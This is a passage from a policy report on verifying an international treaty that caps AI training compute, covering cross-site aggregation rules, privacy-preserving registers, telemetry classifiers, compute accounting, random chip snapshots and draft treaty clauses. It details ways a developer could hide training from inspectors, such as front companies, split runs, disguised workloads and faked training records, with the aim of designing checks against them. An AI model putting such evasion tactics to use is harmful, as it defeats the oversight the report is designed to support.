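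The case for feasibility rests on argument rather than an experiment with real customer records. It also assumes that each customer has one identity, which is the hardest part to ensure in practice. If a developer rents through four front companies with different owners on paper, a register will list four customers. Checks on who controls a company reduce this problem but won't eliminate it.

### Adding totals without showing them

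A register that lists every large customer would be valuable to competitors and spies. To keep names out of it, providers could replace each customer's verified company number with a code, made using a secret key that all of them share but the register doesn't have. Each company would then have the same code at every provider, so the register's staff could match its records without learning its name. If the codes were made without a secret key, the staff could identify customers by running every known company number through the same procedure and looking for matches.

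Providers can hide the amounts as well. Each one splits its figure into random parts that add up to the true amount and sends one part to each of three independent computers. In this example the unit is 10^24 FLOP:

| Provider | True amount | Part for computer 1 | Part for computer 2 | Part for computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | −3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
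| Sum | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Each computer adds up its own column, and the three results sum to 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, or 1.2×10^25 FLOP. No computer receives any provider's true amount. A real system would draw the random parts from an enormous range, so that a single part revealed nothing about the true amount. It could also output only whether the total exceeds the threshold. Each computer needs a different operator, because anyone who controlled all three could combine the parts and recover each provider's amount.

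With this method, the providers can include customers below the reporting level, so nobody has to send follow-up queries. But the method can't detect a false figure from a provider or match two identities that the providers have failed to connect. Inspectors would still have to compare a sample of the entries with bills and power records. Heim and colleagues call for privacy-preserving exchanges of this kind but don't specify a procedure.

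### Trade secrets, competition law and surveillance

A laboratory's chip-hours can be a trade secret, because rivals who see a sudden jump in its rentals can infer that it has started a large run. Some of those rivals are cloud companies themselves, which is a good reason not to let providers see one another's records. Confidentiality is a weaker objection to a register held by a public body, since tax offices handle equally sensitive figures. The register could publish nothing about individual customers and delete records after a fixed period.

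Competition law is a problem if providers exchange customer lists directly, because they could use them to divide up the market or coordinate prices. The problem is much smaller if they send figures without prices to a public body and receive no rival's data in return. Even a query from the register reveals that the customer also rents elsewhere, but the register could hide this by also asking about randomly chosen customers. American law already allows banks to share information on suspected money laundering and protects them from liability when they do. Treaty members could give cloud providers similar protection.

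The objection that reporting could enable surveillance is the hardest to answer. Tan notes that US intelligence agencies may be able to see Chinese developers' work when it runs on American clouds, and counts this as a possible reason to keep allowing them access. A Chinese customer could reasonably suspect that a reporting system served the same purpose. Customers of Chinese providers have a similar worry, because a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to assist China's intelligence services. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

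A treaty can limit the damage by collecting records of chip-hours but not code, and by banning any other use of those records. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government. National registers could extend this approach by keeping customer names within the country and sending only ID codes and compute amounts to the treaty body. A government could still demand more from its own providers under other laws, but it can already do that without a treaty.

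Customers might also leave. Tan warns that American checks could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. A treaty with both countries as members would remove that incentive, because providers would have the same duties whichever chips they used. A provider in a non-member state could still advertise that it asks customers no questions.

### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

If a cloud provider could tell training from other work, inspectors would know which of its customers to question first. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier classifiers that had reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but mostly in standardised tests, and they thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice.

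In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a method that uses only readings Nvidia chips already provide. Every second, a program records nine values, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data moving in and out. It doesn't inspect code, weights or training data. Training is detectable in these readings because it uses about three times as much energy per token as running the model.

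The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 used finished models and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chips were doing. They then trained a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a sample shows training.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other workloads. It was also at least 99.4 per cent accurate on types of chip that were not in its training data. It was less accurate on new disguises, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the most difficult cases, where the person hiding the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise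 than training on one, which is encouraging because large runs use many chips.

Even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At the rates in the study, the classifier would flag 99 of the training jobs and 303 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. That is acceptable if flagged customers are only questioned, but not if they lose access.

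The experiments were also small, using about 117 chip-hours in total and at most eight chips per machine, whereas a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours. The study didn't include chips from other makers. The results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings, which is a serious difficulty when the data centre's owner is hiding a run, and Rahman and Tajdari say protected hardware would be necessary. An ordinary cloud customer has less opportunity to interfere, but some customers rent whole machines and control all the software on them.

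A provider also can't use the classifier to decide which chip-hours to leave out of a customer's total. Generating synthetic data, or attempts at a task for reinforcement learning, runs a model without changing its weights, so it may look the same as answering users' questions. So the provider should report all the chip-hours and mark those that looked like training, and the customer should have to show what the rest produced.

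## Checking that nothing was left out of the sum

A customer who can show what every rented chip-hour produced can't have used those chips for a secret training run. The aggregation rules don't require that proof. They only add up the training that developers and cloud providers declare, so a correctly calculated total can still omit undeclared training. If a developer declares 8×10^24 FLOP for a model and secretly trains it with another 8×10^24, an inspector who follows every rule will conclude that the model is lawful.

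Inspectors therefore also need an upper limit on undeclared computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that this computation can take place on chips the inspectors know about or on chips they don't, and that small violations in the two places can combine into a large one. If inspectors can rule out only hidden computation of 10^25 FLOP or more in each place, a developer could hide 9×10^24 FLOP in each and train one model with 1.8×10^25. The paper proposes halving the limit for each place, here to 5×10^24 FLOP.

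### Calculating the remainder

For known chips, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors check the entries. They then calculate

remainder = (chips × time × computing rate) − work shown to be something else

The operator passes if the remainder is too small for a violation.

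Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40 per cent of that peak. In a year, the chips perform

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.26×10^27 FLOP

A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be less than 1 per cent of this. Even if the declared work doesn't use the faster pace assumed in the earlier examples, with 8-bit numbers at half the peak rate, a hidden run could, and it would then take up even less of the chips' time.

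| Hidden run to exclude | Work to account for, if the hidden run is as slow as the rest | Chip time to account for, if it runs at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 92% | 96.8% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 99.92% | 99.97% |

Inspectors have to add up the work left unaccounted for at all of a company's sites, just as they add up the declared amounts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents performs 1.26×10^25 FLOP a year at the slower pace, so it can exclude a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by accounting for just 21 per cent of its work, a much smaller share than a large site needs. But if the company divides its 100,000 chips among 100 such sites and each passes this test separately, the work left unaccounted for could total almost 10^27 FLOP.

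Inspectors also have to add up unexplained compute over time. If a treaty allowed 1 per cent of compute to go unexplained each month, the company could pass every monthly check and still hide 1.26×10^25 FLOP in a year.

### How exact the accounts can be

An operator can account for chip time by proving what the chips did. For a declared training run, the operator supplies the data, settings and saved weights, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen segments on a cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared run probably took place. The operator can also prove that the chips could not have done certain work, for example because they had no power.

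Proof that a run took place doesn't show how much chip time it needed. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5×10^25 because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. An operator could falsely claim to have done this and use the extra 5×10^24 FLOP for something else. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third, or 3.3×10^24, so inspectors should ask the operator to explain the other 1.7×10^24.

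The share of their peak rate that the chips achieve is a bigger source of error. Baker and colleagues note that it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Inspectors must assume a figure to convert declared operations into chip-hours. If they assume 40 per cent and the company's engineers can reach 41, the company can finish its declared work early and use the spare time for about 3×10^25 FLOP of secret training, three times the threshold.

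Assuming a higher figure closes this gap but causes false alarms. If inspectors assume 40 per cent of peak speed, an honest company whose chips achieve only 35 per cent will be unable to account for an eighth of its chip-hours, enough for a run of 1.6×10^26 FLOP. Even the weather can matter. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which is more than the 0.8 per cent that would hide a run of 10^25 FLOP.

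Inspectors could estimate the operations from electricity use instead, but the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the memory traffic and the cooling, so one meter reading can fit several amounts of work. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, then declare only 100 of each. Baker and colleagues would prevent this by requiring the more efficient explanation for each server's readings. They still consider external sensors most suitable where a small undeclared fraction is acceptable.

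For the company with 100,000 chips, compute accounting might therefore rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, even if the assumed rate were off by three percentage points. It is unlikely to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP without other evidence.

### Snapshots and random checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method that doesn't require an account of every hour of chip use. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of a model's weights held in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy and used to identify it. Because the moments are random, the owner can't swap in harmless weights just before a copy is made.

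Inspectors then take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must produce the matching weights and a record of the training that produced them. Inspectors test the record by repeating segments of the training on a trusted cluster. A false record should fail this test, so the owner should not be able to hide a run by submitting one.

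Inspectors would have to examine 771 out of 100,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP, they would have to examine about 24,300, almost a quarter of the total. These figures assume one snapshot every ten days on average. They apply to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken below the threshold doesn't prove a violation. Shavit suggests halving the threshold used in the calculation to make up for this.

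If several owners each contribute a few chips, an audit of one owner is less likely to find the run. Shavit proposes sampling from all owners' chips as if they belonged to one owner. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 checks a year. One inspector might manage 1,000 a year, so about 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

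Shavit proves that an evader cannot lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips and using each for less time. The run's total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too. With more chips, fewer of those snapshots fall on a chip that already has one, where they would add little. More chips therefore hold a snapshot, and a random check is more likely to find one.

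If the run takes W chip-days, each chip works for t days, and a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the expected number of chips with at least one snapshot is

(W / t) × (1 − e^(−ft))

This number falls as t rises. One derivative in the published proof is wrong, but the result holds because 1 − e^(−ft) grows more slowly than t. The table applies the formula to a run of 120,000 chip-days, about 10^25 FLOP at the faster pace. It assumes that inspectors check 30 chips out of 100,000 after the run ends.

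| Chips used | Days on each | Expected snapshots | Chips with at least one | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30 | 12,000 | 3,801 | 69% |
| 12,000 | 10 | 12,000 | 7,585 | 91% |
| 40,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 10,367 | 96% |

Using fewer chips for longer only slightly lowers the chance of finding a snapshot, because inspectors get more opportunities to sample each chip during a longer run. In Shavit's calculations, making a run last 100 times longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

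The theorem assumes that inspectors know about every chip and sample them at random, that every chip takes snapshots at the same average rate, and that the owner cannot stop or erase snapshots without leaving traces. It also assumes that a snapshot is enough to identify the prohibited run. This last assumption fails if the developer declares the four quarters of a run as four separate models, because a snapshot from the first quarter leads to an accurate record of only 2.5×10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would find the computation but would still need a linking test to connect the quarters.

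Later work casts doubt on these assumptions more than on the mathematics. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. They expect owners could get around checks built into AI chips unless the industry makes a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. They also warn that an owner might fake a training record that passes when inspectors repeat only parts of the training, so inspectors need further tests. Shavit's paper itself notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and these unmonitored chips limit how small a run the scheme can detect.

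### Does splitting help the evader?

Rahman rates several other measures by how well they would work against secret training at many sites. The ratings are judgments, not test results.

| Measure | Effect of splitting on detection | Against non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Easier | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | Easier | High | Low |
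| Short-notice inspections | Each site is harder to find, but there are more of them | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | Harder | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Harder | Very low | Very low |

He gives the cluster memory limit a medium rating against both groups.

A **chip registry** records who owns each AI chip, where it is, and when it changes hands or goes out of use. Splitting a run helps inspectors who use the registry, because it wastes computation and so requires more chips. In one of Rahman's simulations, 34 sites with 16 chips each train for two years to match what a single site could achieve with 10^25 FLOP. The split run uses about 2.7×10^25 FLOP and needs 544 chips instead of about 200.

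Suppose an evader diverts chips from a registered stock of 100,000, and inspectors ask to see 500 chosen at random. If 200 chips are gone, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 544 are gone, the chance is 93 per cent. But this check can't find smuggled chips that never entered the registry. An evader could also use old, unregistered chips, because some training methods can combine different types of chip.

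Location checks could reduce the need for visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem further away, but anyone who extracts the secret key that signs the replies can answer from another device. Chips that stop replying are also worth checking, especially if many stop at once.

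**Interconnect limits** restrict how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing declared data centres into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links outside it. The pods could still answer text queries, which need little traffic, but ordinary training across pods would be too slow. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. This method avoids the problems with recalculation and efficiency because it establishes what the chips could not have done.

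Low-communication training weakens this argument. At the faster pace, one pod of 128 H100s performs about 4×10^24 FLOP a year, so three pods that exchange updates could together pass 10^25 FLOP in a year. Rahman calculates that sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents can exchange updates using less than 40 megabits per second each. A pod's bandwidth limit would have to be strict enough to stop such exchanges, and a limit that strict could also prevent the pod from producing images or video.

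Rahman's low rating against states applies to the broader measure of capping the internet connections of everyone who might be hiding chips. The average American home connection already downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s, so a cap low enough to be effective would affect millions of households. Monitoring traffic instead would reveal little, because most of it is encrypted and an evader can vary its timing and route. Limits inside a declared data centre are much more practical.

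**Whistleblowing** becomes more likely as the number of sites grows, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment. Suppose a secret run needs 20 people at one site, or five at each of 34 sites. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent with one site and 82 per cent with 34. A loyal and closely watched workforce would make both figures much lower.

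Rewards could make insiders more likely to report unauthorised training. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorised training. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers from their own governments by having many employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors. If every visit lasts equally long, nobody outside can tell who reported something.

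**Short-notice inspections** are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site. Sixteen chips fit in an ordinary building, and no inspectorate can search every building. But once another source points to one site, the equipment there may reveal the rest of the network. Rahman recommends visiting several suspected sites at once, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some sites. He cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities. Those inspections were at declared sites, so they are a better precedent for checking known data centres than for searching for secret ones.

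### Comparing the ratings with the six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

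Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and almost ready to use, but unproven against a state that involves only a small, loyal group. Rahman takes much the same view, rating them high against non-state groups and low against states.

They differ more on inspections for hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues treat inspections as a supplement because inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, particularly if training is spread over many small clusters. They expect whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory onwards to be better at revealing such sites. Rahman's medium rating makes sense if inspectors have leads from those sources.

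The six layers are also designed to detect large operations, with thousands of chips running for several months. At the faster pace, 1,000 H100s take almost four months to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is at the edge of that range, but only 12 days to reach 10^24. Enforcing a 10^24 threshold would mean detecting much smaller projects than the layers were designed to find.

### What exists today

Governments could start the simplest checks with existing chips. They could count chips, install cameras, require registers of chip use and set up whistleblower programmes. The table gives the preparation times that Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024.

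| Measure | Estimated preparation | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres | Under 1 year | None |
| Registers of what chips did | Under 1 year | None |
| Limits on links between pods | Under 1 year | Modified network equipment |
| Repeating parts of declared training | 1–5 years | A cluster both sides trust |
| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | Chips that can protect a secret key |
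| Tamper-proof monitoring devices | 2–5 years | New chips, or new devices beside existing ones |

Many of these times depend on research that may have started late. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no attention. Rahman wrote in 2026 that location checks did not exist on current hardware and could not be added later to chips without suitable firmware. Even if every new chip had these features, older chips would remain a gap for as long as they were useful.

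### When the remainder is too large

A large remainder justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that there was a secret run. If it were treated as proof, an honest company whose chips achieve 35 per cent of their peak rate would be punished for poor engineering. To prevent such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help operators reach the assumed efficiency. Operators might pay for this help, since higher efficiency would lower their running costs.

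For unclear cases, the same paper lists responses of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks at the site, a temporary pause of its chips, and partial penalties. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips has an unexplained remainder of 3×10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could first have it repeat some declared jobs on its own chips while they measure the speed. If the jobs run as slowly as the records suggest, the remainder shrinks or disappears. If they run faster, inspectors can install sensors on individual chips, interview staff and ask for the missing records.

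Each step needs a deadline, because 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. If the company can't explain the remainder by the deadline, it should have to switch off enough chips to prevent a violation, or move them into isolated pods, while the investigation continues. This costs an honest company much less than closing the whole data centre.

A company that refuses the checks should not benefit from the uncertainty this creates. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

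## Writing the clause and testing it on three cases

Inspectors can accuse a developer of exceeding a threshold only if the treaty defines exactly which compute they may add together. The illustrative clause below, which does not come from any existing treaty or proposal, only sets out how to calculate a model's total training compute. A separate article would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, require a licence for it or attach safety duties.

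> 1. **Operations.** A model's training compute is the sum of all operations used to train its weights, to generate its training data, and to train the earlier models from which its weights or data derive. Each run counts once. Recomputation, rejected updates and discarded versions do not count if the developer documents them.
> 2. **Links.** Compute is added together if it contributed to the same model, regardless of the site, firm, account or state. Copies of a model that exchange updates, directly or through an intermediary, are one model.
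> 3. **Period.** Compute counts toward a model's total no matter when it was used. A site, corporate group or cloud customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP within 36 months must show which models the compute went into.
> 4. **Exemptions.** Contributions of up to 10^23 FLOP each do not count as long as they total no more than 5×10^23 FLOP for one model. Compute that others used to write publicly available text does not count. A developer who adds no more than 5×10^23 FLOP to a public model has no duties under this article.
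> 5. **Declaration.** Whoever directs the training and decides who receives the weights must declare the total. The declaration is due before the total so far, plus 30 days of training at full speed on the assigned chips, exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Paragraph 1 counts all compute that shaped the finished weights. Paragraph 2 disregards how a run is divided among sites, firms and accounts because the division doesn't change the model. Paragraph 3 has no time limit for models because old training stays in the weights, while the 36-month window gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. Paragraph 4 exempts small projects, with a cap so that many small contributions can't add up to a large uncounted total. Paragraph 5 puts the duty on the one participant who knows the whole plan, and applies it early enough for someone to stop the plan.

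### Fixed tests or a test of purpose

The tests in this clause are factual, so a developer can work out the result before it starts training. But it can also look for an arrangement the drafters didn't foresee. Tax treaties have the same problem, and many now include a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets the authorities refuse a benefit because of an arrangement's purpose.

The most widely used of these is the principal purpose test in the multilateral tax convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It targets companies that route income through a country mainly to use that country's tax treaties. According to the text in the Canada Revenue Agency's *Principal Purpose Test in the Multilateral Instrument*, a taxpayer loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude from all the facts that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of the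 arrangement. *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model* gives the same rule in the OECD's model treaty, including its exception for benefits that accord with the "object and purpose" of the treaty's provisions.

By October 2024 more than 100 countries had signed the convention, which covered about 1,950 tax treaties, but Bloomberg Law's *Courts Worldwide Diverge in Applying the Principal Purpose Test* (2024) found hardly any precedents. SC Lowy, a Luxembourg holding company with an owner in the Cayman Islands, claimed tax relief on its Indian income, and an Indian tax tribunal ruled on the claim that December. Wolters Kluwer's *Lowy* describes the ruling as the first to apply the test to such a company. The tribunal sided with SC Lowy because only 13.9 per cent of its investments were in India and it had real expenses in Luxembourg, such as rent and legal fees, so the tribunal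 did not have to consider the exception. It is still unclear how a tribunal would rule on a company with no real business of its own and 80 per cent of its investments in the country granting the relief.

Bloomberg Law's *India Ruling Reinforces Limits on Tax Agency’s Treaty Actions* (2025) reports that, in another Indian case, a court rejected the tax agency's use of the test against Ireland-based companies because the agency had not given public notice that the test would apply. A compute treaty could fail in the same way if a member ratified it without properly writing the aggregation clause into national law.

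A British tax case shows how much can depend on a treaty's wording. An Irish company, Burlington, bought a debt owed by the British arm of the failed bank Lehman Brothers and sought a tax exemption on the interest. The UK–Ireland treaty refused the exemption if a main purpose of the deal was "to take advantage of" it. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the tax authority took this to mean simply obtaining the benefit, while Burlington argued that it required some abuse or artificiality. The authority lost before two tribunals and then in the Court of Appeal (Singh, 2026, *HMRC's appeal dismissed*). The principal purpose test has since replaced that wording, but according to KPMG's *Treaty relief and purpose tests*, the reasoning is still relevant because relying on a treaty benefit is not in itself an abuse.

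Critics' main objection is that purpose tests are unpredictable. Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* warns that taxpayers and authorities can apply the same test in opposite ways. Taxpayers also worry about arrangements that have a genuine commercial purpose alongside the tax benefit, according to South Centre's *Combatting Tax Treaty Abuse* (2021). International Tax Review's *Canada* reports that Canada accepted the test only as an interim measure and planned to negotiate more specific limits on who can claim benefits.

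These objections are even stronger for compute. A developer with four sites can truthfully say that no single site had enough electricity, and a court might need years to decide whether that was the main reason for splitting the run, while the 3×10^25 FLOP run itself takes 35 days. The clause should therefore rely mainly on fixed tests.

A purpose test is still useful for methods nobody has invented yet. Suppose researchers find a way to transfer abilities from one model to another without using the first model's weights or output. Paragraph 1 would not cover the first model's compute, but a general clause could let the treaty body count it if one of the developer's main purposes was to stay below the threshold.

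*The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law* argues that the tax version of this general clause may not be used to add requirements that the parties to a treaty never intended. Likewise, the clause in a compute treaty should not be used to combine models that paragraph 2 is meant to keep separate.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of the problem in its rule on chip clusters. It forbids states to break up clusters in order to evade registration "or to cause" a cluster to fall outside the definition. On a natural reading, the second phrase covers any breakup that has this effect, even if nobody can prove it was intended. The draft has no similar wording for training runs.

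### Who has to prove the link

Paragraph 2 requires evidence that two amounts went into the same model, and most of that evidence is in the developers' hands. A rebuttable presumption deals with this by treating the amounts as linked until the developers show otherwise. The treaty could add the following sentence to paragraph 2:

> If training by persons under common control, at one site, or with shared training code exceeds 10^25 FLOP in total, it counts as training of one model unless those persons show that it produced separate models.

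Mondaq's *International tax update* concludes from the Lowy case, which involved the Indian tax agency, that authorities need substantial evidence to refuse a treaty benefit. Without a presumption, inspectors would have to meet the same standard before seeing any training logs, and they would rarely succeed.

The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models is also a presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission generally presumes a significant change above that mark and otherwise decides case by case. The MIRI draft goes further: it treats anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above its limits as aiming to create superintelligence, and the definition offers no way to rebut this.

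A presumption burdens honest developers. Suppose a company trains 20 separate models on one campus with 10^24 FLOP each. The total is 2×10^25 FLOP, so the company has to show that the models are separate. Comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons, but 20 lineage records are enough if each lists the starting weights, data and compute for one model. Inspectors can check a few records by repeating parts of the training.

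A company with good records can manage that. It is much harder for a small laboratory whose only engineer has left, or that lost its logs in a disk failure. The treaty body could provide free logging software and accept other evidence, such as saved copies of the weights. The presumption should affect only the count and the duty to answer questions. A fine or a criminal charge should require proof that the models were in fact a single model.

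### Early notice as a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. Here, developers could qualify by giving notice before training starts, listing their partners, the models they build on, the planned compute and a stopping point for each model. If the treaty body raised no objection within 30 days, it would accept the models as separate for as long as the developers kept to the plan. The protection would end if the notice was false or someone merged the models.

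*Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, an earlier version of the MIRI draft, had a similar rule under which a training run was approved if the treaty's secretariat did not respond to a notice within 30 days, although the secretariat could extend that period as often as it wanted. The version by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site instead.

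The stricter rule makes sense for a run that needs permission, because an overworked office could otherwise approve a dangerous model by missing a deadline. The office's silence is less risky when developers claim only that their models are separate and that each stays below the limit, because the treaty body can still check that claim later. The safe harbour should never change the count.

Notice has to come early. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when it becomes known or foreseeable that a model has "high impact capabilities", according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. In that time, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold.

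Developers may fear that a notice will reveal their plans to competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets governments report production of Schedule 3 chemicals in ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Under a compute treaty, the treaty body could share only ranges with other states, but it needs exact figures itself because it can't tell whether several ranges add up to more than the threshold.

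### Settling disputes while the chips are running

A developer that disagrees with its own government can go to a national court, but disputes between states need a separate procedure. Under *Article XIV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the states concerned first consult each other. The Executive Council can offer to mediate and recommend a time limit. The states can also go to the International Court of Justice if both agree, and the Convention's main bodies can ask the court for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's permission.

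This could take far longer than a training run, so Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines. A state has to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation. Even in five days, 10,000 H100s perform 4.3×10^24 FLOP.

The next step in the MIRI draft is weaker. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides by consensus whether there was a violation, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

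Whether two runs trained the same model is mostly a technical question, so a small panel of independent experts could decide it within, say, 14 days. Its decision would stand unless the council agreed to overturn it, so a veto would keep the decision in place instead of blocking it. If the combined total might exceed the threshold, training should stop until the panel decides. A developer that wins would lose two weeks, and the treaty could compensate it for the cost of the idle chips.

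### Updating the numbers without amending the treaty

The drafters should put the linking test and the duty to declare in the main text, and the figures and conversion rules in a technical annex that is easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction in Article XV. An amendment to the main text needs a special conference, a majority of all members with no vote against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. A technical change to an annex is approved if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The change normally takes effect 180 days after members learn of its approval.

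Even the simplified procedure is slow. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding nerve agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and members adopted the change in November 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. The OPCW's head called the decisions adopted then the first update of the chemical lists in the treaty's history, according to China Daily. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that would need 10^25 FLOP at the start of those 13 months could be matched with about 3×10^24 at the end.

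The MIRI draft is much faster. The head of its technical body can immediately change thresholds and the permitted cluster size if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This speed is valuable, but the draft doesn't forbid reissuing the same emergency change every month. A treaty should forbid that and allow emergency changes only to tighten the limits, since loosening them is never urgent.

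It can be hard to tell which changes are merely technical. MIRI brought a whole class of slow chips with large memories under registration by adding "or accelerator memory" to a definition. Changes to what the treaty covers should therefore need broader approval than corrections to a conversion rate. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing standards every three or six months. That schedule would work well for conversion rates and default figures, but applying it to the linking test would unsettle developers.

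### One developer at four leased sites

A developer leases four sites with 2,500 H100s each and uses 7.5×10^24 FLOP at each to train one model. The clause covers this case because the sites' copies exchange updates, which makes them one model with a total of 3×10^25 FLOP. The developer has to declare the run before it starts, because its 10,000 chips could perform 2.6×10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The site owners only confirm how much chip time they supplied.

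The result would change if paragraph 2 linked only amounts "used at the same site", because the developer could then file four truthful declarations, each with a stopping point of 7.5×10^24 FLOP.

Deleting the sentence about copies would do less harm, because each exchange merges the four copies and the merged model inherits all their compute. But it would reopen the argument that each site trains its own model between exchanges.

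### Ten universities with shared code and data

Ten universities share training code and data, but each trains its own model with 2×10^24 FLOP. Together they use 2×10^25 FLOP with shared code, so the presumption applies. They can rebut it with ten lineage records, or give joint notice in advance and use the safe harbour. Each model then counts separately, and none is covered because each used only a fifth of the threshold.

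The result stands if the shared data consists of books and web pages. But if each university's model writes text for a common pool and all ten models then train on it, every model derives partly from the other nine, so each has a total of at least 2×10^25 FLOP. The universities might cross the threshold without realising it, which is a good reason to require a label on machine-written training data. They would also cross it if they merged the ten models.

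A general anti-avoidance clause could also create doubt if an email showed that the universities chose ten small models because one large model would have needed a licence. That motive shouldn't matter, because the treaty permits separate small models and, as in the Burlington case, using a limit as intended is not an abuse.

Replacing "the same model" with "the same project" in paragraph 2 would reverse the result, because the universities' total would then be 2×10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues note that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, to avoid repeating checks on very similar ones. Such wording could easily cover these universities. The numerical threshold also matters. The MIRI draft would ban all ten models even without aggregation, because each exceeds 10^24 FLOP.

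### Five firms that fine-tune one public model

A laboratory publishes a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP. Five unrelated firms then fine-tune it, each using 6×10^23 FLOP. The result depends on whether each firm continues from the previous firm's version or starts from the original. The totals below are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Firm | Continuing from the previous version | Starting from the original |
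|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
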